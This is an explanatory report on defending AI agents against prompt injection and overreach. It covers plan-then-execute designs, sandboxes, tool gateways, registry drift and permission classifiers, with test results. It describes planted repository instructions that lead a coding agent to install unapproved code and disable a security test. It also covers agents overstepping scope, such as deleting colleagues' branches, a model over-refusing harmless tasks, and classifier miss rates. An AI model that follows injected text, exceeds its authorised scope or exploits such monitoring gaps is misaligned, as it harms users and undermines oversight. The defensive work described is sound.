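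Users can also easily break both rules by accident when they combine tools themselves. Someone might connect an agent to a mailbox and later to a web browser, and neither tool's developer would know about the other tool. Willison argues that designs like CaMeL can't help these users, because only the people who build the agent can adopt them. A company that controls which tools its employees may connect can check the combination centrally.

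### Are narrow agents enough?

All of these designs limit an agent's ability to handle situations that nobody planned for, which is part of what makes agents attractive. In the safest version of the coding agent in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case study, a quarantined model reads outside documentation and reduces it to a strictly formatted list of functions, perhaps with names of no more than 30 characters. The agent never sees the explanations or example code, so it would be much less useful to a company that wanted help with unfamiliar software.

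The usual reply is that most business tasks are narrow, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 already used structured workflows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to reduce an email and calendar assistant's usefulness only slightly, because outsiders' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. Tests by Kolluri and colleagues provide some support. On simulated websites where agents had to post a comment or vote for a post, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, blocked every attack and completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The injected text often distracted the unprotected agent.

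But a narrow task can still depend on untrusted content. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. The request is short, but the sender's text has to determine what the assistant looks up, whereas a monthly report might take fifty steps that never change. The developers can restrict the search to one folder and the reply to that sender, but the sender may be the attacker.

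A company gives up little by fixing an agent's plan in advance if outsiders' text doesn't need to influence the choice of action, as with Maria's schedule. When the text does need to influence that choice, the company can narrow the job until a mistake would be tolerable, have a person check the consequential step, or accept the risk. General-purpose agents do many tasks that require this kind of influence, and the objection still applies to those tasks.

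### What has reached products

Documented products more often use parts of these designs than a complete design. The clearest example is the agent in Google's Chrome browser. Its planning model reads web pages, which breaks the central rule of the dual-model pattern, but Google added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, whose architecture it describes as partly inspired by that pattern and by CaMeL. The critic receives only a summary of the proposed action's properties, not the page, and can veto the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. Google also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task.

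If the critic never sees the page, hostile text has a much harder time influencing its veto. But the critic is still a model making a judgement, and an action caused by hostile text can look consistent with the user's goal. For example, if Maria asks the agent to buy a printer, a hostile page might steer it towards an overpriced one, and the critic could easily mistake this for an ordinary purchase.

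Other products remove one part of the trifecta. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack, from which researchers found ways to steal data using injected instructions. The vendors usually fixed the flaws by blocking the data's way out, not by making the model ignore the instructions. GitHub's Copilot Chat relies on supervision instead. In a popular code editor, according to Kolluri and colleagues, it can read without asking, but the user has to approve its other tool calls.

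The structured workflows that Pan and colleagues found also resemble plan-then-execute. They give its full protection only if untrusted text can't affect the arguments of a consequential step, such as the account number in a payment.

### Do stronger models make this unnecessary?

Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models in a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

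| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Separating instructions from data between the agents eliminated the remaining successful attacks for every model. A low figure in the middle column doesn't always indicate resistance. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may simply have been too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. GPT-5.5 had the most impressive results, completing 87% of the ordinary tasks and resisting every attack. Both companies have since released newer models.

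Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't mean a model is immune. They cite a large public competition in which attackers adapted to their targets and had some success against every leading model. Kolluri and colleagues cite a similar result for a dozen defences that rely on training or detection. Even for attacks like those in the benchmark, 949 failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. This is why Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, writing that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade".

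Most tests of CaMeL and its successors also use fixed attacks, so their scores warrant some of the same caution. However, while rewording an attack may be enough to overcome a model's own resistance, no wording can add a tool call to a correctly enforced plan. The attacker instead needs a flaw in the interpreter, a badly written policy or a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

Better resistance weakens the case for structural limits where a successful attack would do little harm. An agent that sorts public product reviews may not need CaMeL if its model almost never follows injected text. The case remains strong for an agent that can move money or disclose customer records, because even one successful attack may do unacceptable harm.

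Stronger models also lose less performance under the limits. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' industrial tests, CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, by only 13.4 percentage points on average, well below the average drop for all five models. A model that plans better writes programs that allow for more of what could happen. If that trend continues, the models that least need a fixed plan will also lose the least by following one.

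## How do sandboxes, gateways and checks at the resource contain an agent?

Containment limits the effects of any action the agent attempts, whether the cause is hostile text, a mistake or the agent going beyond its task, while a fixed plan restricts which actions hostile text can trigger. A sandbox limits the files, processes and network destinations available to the agent's code. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks calls the company hasn't allowed. The affected system, such as a payment service or a code repository, can also enforce its own rules.

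### A bug fix with planted instructions

OpenAI's guide for security managers shows how these controls combine with an example. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets structured text. The agent may read the private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request. The repository contains planted instructions to install an unapproved dependency (a package of outside code) and disable a security test.

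Suppose the model follows those instructions. The table expands OpenAI's short account by showing which limit applies to each step.

| What the agent attempts | What limits it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the planted text | Nothing, because it needs to read the code | The text can influence the rest of the run |
| Downloads the package | Network limits that allow only approved package sources | An approved source may carry a malicious package |
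| Runs the package's code | A sandbox around files and processes | The code can read or damage anything it can reach from the sandbox |
| Sends the private code to an outsider | Network limits | Data can leave through a permitted destination |
| Disables the security test | A repository rule that the test must pass before a merge | The agent can still delete the test from its own copy |
| Merges the change | A credential that can't merge, and a protected branch | A reviewer may accept a bad proposal |

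The rule about the test works only if the repository takes the test from somewhere the pull request can't change. Otherwise, the agent could replace the test with one that always passes. OpenAI expects that, with the limits, the agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but the change won't reach the live product.

### Files, processes and the network

Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a typical arrangement. The operating system lets the agent's shell commands, and every program they start, write only in the project folder. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains.

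According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. A manipulated agent could read the keys for logging in to other computers and send them to an attacker if its network access weren't limited, and it could escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access weren't limited.

Some files inside the project folder also need protection. Git, the program that tracks changes to code, can run scripts stored in its own folder. If an agent altered one, the script could run outside the sandbox the next time the developer used Git. Codex makes this folder read-only by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the code editor Zed blocks its agent from writing there too. Limits on reading are often looser. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer unless someone blocks particular folders.

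The cloud version of Codex keeps secrets away from the agent. A set-up phase with network access installs the dependencies that the project specifies. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts. In the parser example, the agent couldn't download the new package.

Some agents need to use a secret while they work. Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub credential in a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks which branch the agent is changing and only then adds the credential to the request. A manipulated agent could still push bad code to the permitted branch.

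Limiting an agent to approved domains restricts it less than it seems to, because a site that supplies code may also accept uploads. After files leaked through one of its own permitted addresses, Anthropic began to treat each approved domain as permission to use everything that domain offers. Claude Code's standard proxy checks the site's name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't tell a download from an upload. A company can install a proxy that does decrypt the traffic, but then has to maintain it.

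### Why a harness is not a sandbox

Some harnesses cap the length of a run. *Harness Engineering* found that the coding agent Hermes is limited to 90 iterations, while OpenCode has no limit unless the user sets one. But once the harness starts a command, the operating system determines what that command can do. Without a sandbox, a command run under a developer's account has all the developer's access. A harness might allow a routine test without detecting that the test starts a script that deletes files.

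A product's sandbox may not cover all of its tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its file-editing tools and MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. To contain those too, a company has to put the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

The harness can run outside the sandbox, as it does in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic first ran both the agent's loop and the code it executes inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond at all, even to help fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and left the code inside. It reports little loss of security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections the code can use.

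If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, by default it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, though administrators can set it to refuse instead. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the model may try to run it again outside the sandbox. This normally requires the user's approval, and administrators can switch the option off.

### Gateways and rules at the resource

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway on Amazon's cloud platform. Once a company attaches policies, the gateway blocks every tool call they don't allow. If the policies would never allow a tool to be used, the gateway also removes it from the list given to the model. A policy might allow refunds below $500 and forbid any refund more than 90 days after the order.

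The gateway's decision depends on information in the request, some of which comes from the model. One of AWS's sample policies gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't change, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call. If the agent wrote 50 when a platinum customer had ordered five, the request would satisfy the policy. The ordering system has the real quantity and could refuse the discount.

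OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The affected system has better information and receives every request, whereas a gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. An agent with a shell, an open network connection and a payment credential could bypass the gateway and contact the payment service directly, but a limit inside that service would still apply. The service can also add up earlier refunds to enforce a limit on the total. Cedar, the language AWS uses for its policies, keeps no record of earlier requests, so another system would have to supply that total.

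Rules at the resource have a different weakness because they rarely take account of the agent's task. In OpenAI's invoice example, the payment service would accept the unauthorised subscription renewal, but a check between the agent and its tools can compare the payment with the task and refuse it. OpenAI therefore recommends both controls, along with limits on the agent's code and monitoring to detect anything that gets through.

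Someone also has to write the rules correctly. In another of AWS's examples, a policy blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition that limits the block to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the policy look stricter. AWS's analysis software can prove that the new policy is more permissive, but it can't tell whether the administrator wanted that.

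### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

If the parser agent misbehaves, ending its process prevents its next step. But a token it has already passed to another service may still work, and a build it started on another server may continue. Revoking the token blocks access to only one system, so the agent can still edit files and use its other credentials. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its tokens as separate operations and wants security teams to be able to do both. The team also has to check that any work the agent handed to other systems has ended.

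Each Claude Cowork session has its own limited token, so revoking it leaves the user's access intact.

### When an approved tool changes

If a company approves a connector as a whole, the agent also gains any actions that later updates add. An agent given a connector to read support tickets could edit them after an update, without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. Remote tools need particular care because their operators can change them at any time, whereas a company can keep a local tool at a fixed version.

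In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 MCP servers in the public registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 4.2% of cases, the address had moved to a different host while the server's name stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a user's software can't distinguish them from a hostile takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show how many read-only servers gained a write action.

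Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of server records changed within 30 days. This is lower than Kraishan's figure partly because Kraishan's covers up to 11 months and excludes servers with a single version. Some descriptions state how many tools a server offers. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Registry Description Drift* (2026) reports that this number rose 248 times in Bharti's data and fell only 17 times. Agents connected to these servers were therefore far more likely to gain tools than to lose them, although some of the new tools may only read data.

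To catch such changes, a company needs an inventory of approved tools. OpenAI's version records each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. The company can add a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's definition that changes whenever the text does. Software can compare hashes each time an agent connects and block new or altered actions until the owner has reviewed them.

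Bharti's results support checking whenever a hash changes and reviewing the full catalogue periodically. Rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed. The workload looks manageable, since the registry had about two description changes a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a company with 50 typical servers would have one to review roughly every ten days. Bharti did not measure changes to the tool definitions themselves, which could be more frequent.

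A hash of a tool's definition can't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to return different results while every server's recorded version stayed the same. Some of these changes may be harmless, since one of the tools reports current conditions.

The labels on tools can also be unreliable. Codex always asks for approval before using a tool if the tool's developer has marked it as destructive, but a new write action might not be marked. A read-only credential protects against both problems, because the ticket system will refuse any edit, whichever actions the connector offers.

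### Defaults in current products

According to documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and AWS, their products restrict different parts of an agent's work. For example, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers and proposes changes through pull requests.

| Product | Default limits | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before most commands; the user has to turn on the sandbox | The sandbox doesn't cover file tools or MCP servers |
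| Codex on a user's computer | Writes only in the workspace, with no network access for commands | If the user turns on the network, commands can reach any destination until someone sets up network rules |
| Codex in the cloud | An isolated container, offline after set-up | Users can allow internet access |
| Copilot cloud agent | A firewall that allows GitHub, common package sources and a few other hosts | The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or set-up steps |
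| AWS's gateway, with policies attached | Blocks tool calls that no policy allows | Calls by other routes avoid it |

When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. In the parser example, the warning could alert the reviewer to the planted text.

The products also differ in who can loosen the limits. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced central control over the firewall, but by default the settings are still controlled in each repository. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes stricter rules for its own staff. Administrators require Codex to run in a sandbox, and users can't override this. Claude Code combines the administrator's list of writable folders with the user's, so users can add folders that the administrator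 never approved.

### Fewer interruptions, more configuration

Sandboxes can reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a code editor, stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The companies counted different events among different users, so their figures don't show which sandbox is better. Both were also promoting a new feature. A large reduction is still plausible because these sandboxes let agents run many commands that would otherwise need approval. Neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevented.

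Sandboxing requires companies to do more configuration. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For example, Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running it outside, which leaves those commands uncontained. Users surveyed for *SideKernel* (2026) most often had difficulty sharing files with the sandbox, getting network connections to work and recreating tools and logins inside it.

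Sandboxes also take work to build and maintain. Cursor's engineers had to build theirs differently for each operating system, and their agents kept retrying blocked commands until the engineers changed the error messages to name the restriction. Isolation can obstruct a company's own security team. Standard monitoring software can't inspect Claude Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on event logs retrieved afterwards.

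Some of the configuration can be automated. Red Hat describes a sandbox that starts with all network access blocked, groups the connections that agents attempt and proposes rules to allow them. A person still needs to review the proposals, because planted text may have led an agent to attempt a connection.

OpenAI warns that people may turn to less controlled tools if controls block legitimate work. It recommends telling operators which control stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. At Cursor, the most common reason agents ask to leave the sandbox is to access the internet. The sandbox removes many routine approvals, but people still have to decide on the requests that could let data out.

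## Who should approve an agent's actions?

Some actions, such as contacting a new website or changing a live system, need approval even when an agent runs in a sandbox. A person can review each action or approve a plan for the whole task. Fixed rules can also allow or block actions, as can an action classifier, a model that assesses each proposed tool call and can pass persistent problems to a person.

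Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, and the agent prepares a command that would delete 40 of them from the shared server, including some that belong to colleagues.

### A person approves each action

The developer knows things that the request doesn't mention, such as that a colleague on leave still needs one of the branches. The developer also has the authority to accept a risk and is accountable for the result. The developer's careful review is therefore hard to improve on. When Anthropic introduced its classifier in March 2026, it wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

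Few people stay that careful. People who see many permission requests tend to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. It doesn't prove trust either, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging the accuracy, safety and consequences of each step.

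Approval prompts can be hard to judge, and users sometimes switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically because users had switched off the prompts or done something similar. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who approves a command that starts a script, for example, also approves everything in the script.

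People do better with clear prompts and short sessions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. Some of the ones they allowed were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third of these participants let the assistant read private messages. The study took around 11 minutes, so it can't show how they would have done after a day of prompts.

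### A person approves the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the source code until the user accepts it. If the task is to clean up old branches, the plan might be to delete every branch older than 90 days, both on the developer's computer and on the server. The developer can remove the server deletions from the plan before the agent deletes anything.

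A plan also shows how actions combine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Someone who sees that a support agent plans to open a price list and then email a customer can ask why the customer needs the list.

The 39% is good evidence that people read plans, but not that they notice dangerous actions in them. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library, and Claude Code labels the option to reject a plan "No, keep planning".

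Approving a plan also restricts the agent less than it seems to. Once the user approves a plan, Claude Code switches to automatic review or to manual approval of edits, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, and that mode governs what the agent does next. In the plan-then-execute designs, by contrast, software limits the agent to the tool calls listed in its plan. Without such enforcement, approving a plan establishes what the user wants but does not ensure that each later action serves it.

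### Fixed rules decide

A fixed rule applies the same way to every request, and persuasion can't change it. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. Just telling the agent "don't push" gives weaker protection. The classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block a push, but the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

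The strictest setting refuses every action that would otherwise need a person's approval, unless a rule already allows it. This works well for automated jobs with predictable steps but poorly for exploratory work, where nobody can list the necessary commands beforehand.

People who tire of prompts also tend to write rules that are too broad, which remove most of the protection along with the interruptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had also allowed Python.

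Yan's study examined the opposite problem, reluctance to commit. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach.

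It isn't clear why. The two groups saw different sets of prompts, and Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after the initial random assignment. But the study does show that if a rule's author sets it to "ask", someone still has to decide whether to approve the action.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

A classifier can interpret a request, which a fixed rule can't, and it gives the same attention to every command. Anthropic's version is called auto mode. It sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

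1. Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that match the user's own narrow rules. It suspends broad rules, such as those for Python, while auto mode is on.
2. It also allows edits to files in the project folder without consulting the classifier, because developers can review and reverse them with version control. The current version makes exceptions for certain protected files.
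3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands that can change something, web requests, calls to outside tools and the creation of subagents.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the first stage flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This keeps model usage costs down because only the few flagged actions go through the slow reasoning.

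Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps hostile text on a web page away from the classifier. A separate check scans tool results for such text and warns the agent about suspected injections. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions.

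The drawback is that the classifier can lack relevant facts. It would receive the command to delete 40 branches, but not the list of owners that the agent had just read. Anthropic has since given the classifier some more information, including the project's standing instructions and, before a command that might discard unsaved work, whether any unsaved work exists.

The classifier compares the action with a list of dangerous categories, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose itself counts as unauthorised. "Clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server, so auto mode should block the agent from deleting branches there. To lift the block, the developer has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, in this case the branches on the server. Companies can add their own categories and list the systems they trust.

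When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action that triggered the prompt. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. Subagents go through the same checks, and the classifier also reviews each subagent's task before the subagent starts and its work when it finishes.

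### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows. In March 2026, Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured the false-negative rate on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

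| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. It can release harmless actions but can't catch anything the first stage missed, so false blocks fall and misses rise. Anthropic accepted more misses to cut false blocks from 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls.

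The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. These figures are for a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

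Even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. If ten of 10,000 calls were dangerous, a classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the rest would make about eight correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent can usually recover from them. But the number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm was prevented. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the payroll company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. Unless someone checks the denials, that figure could equally reflect mistaken blocks.

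### OpenAI's equivalent

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it relies more on the sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent decides whether to approve requests to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's boundaries stay the same.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

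In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that aimed to run outside code or send data out. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included injections that deleted or altered data, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious. The 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real incidents.

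The two reviewers also receive different information. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Codex reviewer reads shortened tool results and can look things up without changing them. It could find out who owns the 40 branches. It also reads text that an attacker may have written, which Claude Code's classifier is designed not to read. OpenAI says that its red teams misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it doesn't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

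### Do people or classifiers catch more danger?

Anthropic published its main comparison in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permissions. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

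The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Developers whose own databases were at risk would probably read more carefully than the testers, who had nothing at stake because they worked in a special environment, not on their own projects, and who may have been eager to finish. But developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier, and the 97% approval rate among real users gives little reason to expect that.

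A more serious limitation is the choice of commands in the test, which was commissioned by Anthropic, the classifier's maker. The commands were clearly dangerous, and classifiers should do well on those. Real overeager actions, however, often look like sensible progress on the task, and the 17% miss rate in March came from such cases. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that habitual clicking provides little protection, but weaker evidence that the classifier will catch 89% of what goes wrong in practice.

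The testers' decline also shows why asking more often can backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, concludes that the safest policy sends only some actions to a reviewer, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions in a session, ten of them dangerous. If a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, reviewing everything catches about 0.6 of the ten on average. If a filter sends the same reviewer only 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 1.4. The filter only helps if it blocks the other two or has them checked another way, and the reviewer still misses most of the eight.

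A person can also approve an action that a model was right to flag. In another part of Yan's study, a model reviewed the assistant's actions and sent all seven out-of-scope ones to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Claude Code avoids much of this problem by returning a blocked action to the agent, so a person sees only repeated failures.

### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

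These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Comparing the two modes overall would also require knowing what share of manual and auto-mode sessions Anthropic's systems flagged, which it did not report. For example, if they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, the ranking would reverse, with serious harm in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions.

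Users also chose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. That would make manual sessions look worse even if the reviewers were careful. The result is consistent with the experiment with testers, but it can't establish by itself that auto mode prevents harm.

The same problem affects the productivity figure. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests. Some gain is plausible because, according to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But enthusiastic users probably adopt new features first and would have produced more anyway. More experienced users also tend to let agents run without approval. To estimate the effect fairly, Anthropic would have to switch the mode on for randomly chosen teams, and even that would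 measure pull requests instead of the value of finished software.

### How well the reviewers resist attacks

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% across those Apollo had shared and a separate set it had kept secret.

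Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent and model | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
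| Codex 0.144.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded, and they reflect the models more than the reviewers. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Auto-review had many more attacks to prevent, and it stopped about two-thirds of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The test left out the protections built into each company's own browser tools, so it doesn't measure the complete products.

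The Codex result is also out of date, because OpenAI had already released a new version of Auto-review when Anthropic published the figures. Yang and colleagues tested Codex 0.164.0 in their November study, but no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in their 244 injection cases, so the reviewers had no attack to stop.

Auto mode scored zero in this test, but a security researcher reported a successful prompt injection attack against it after it became the default.

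### When the request leaves out the limits

Ordinary vague requests may be a bigger problem than attacks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81%. Anthropic's own tests, which used different cases, found 17%.

Yang and colleagues used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a typical task, the agent had to delete old files from a series of experiments but wasn't told whose files it could delete. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions, so they could barely distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

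Stronger reviewing models didn't solve the problem, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Reviewers could only have guessed the rule. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could affect, and asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again.

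| | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The figures for Claude Code also show how inconsistent a classifier can be when it has to guess. It approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions in the original runs. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 without the added sentence, it approved 10 on one occasion and 16 on another.

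Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. In one run, the Codex reviewer classified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that their effects were small or reversible. This confuses the severity of an action with whether the user allowed it, since even a minor deletion can be unauthorised.

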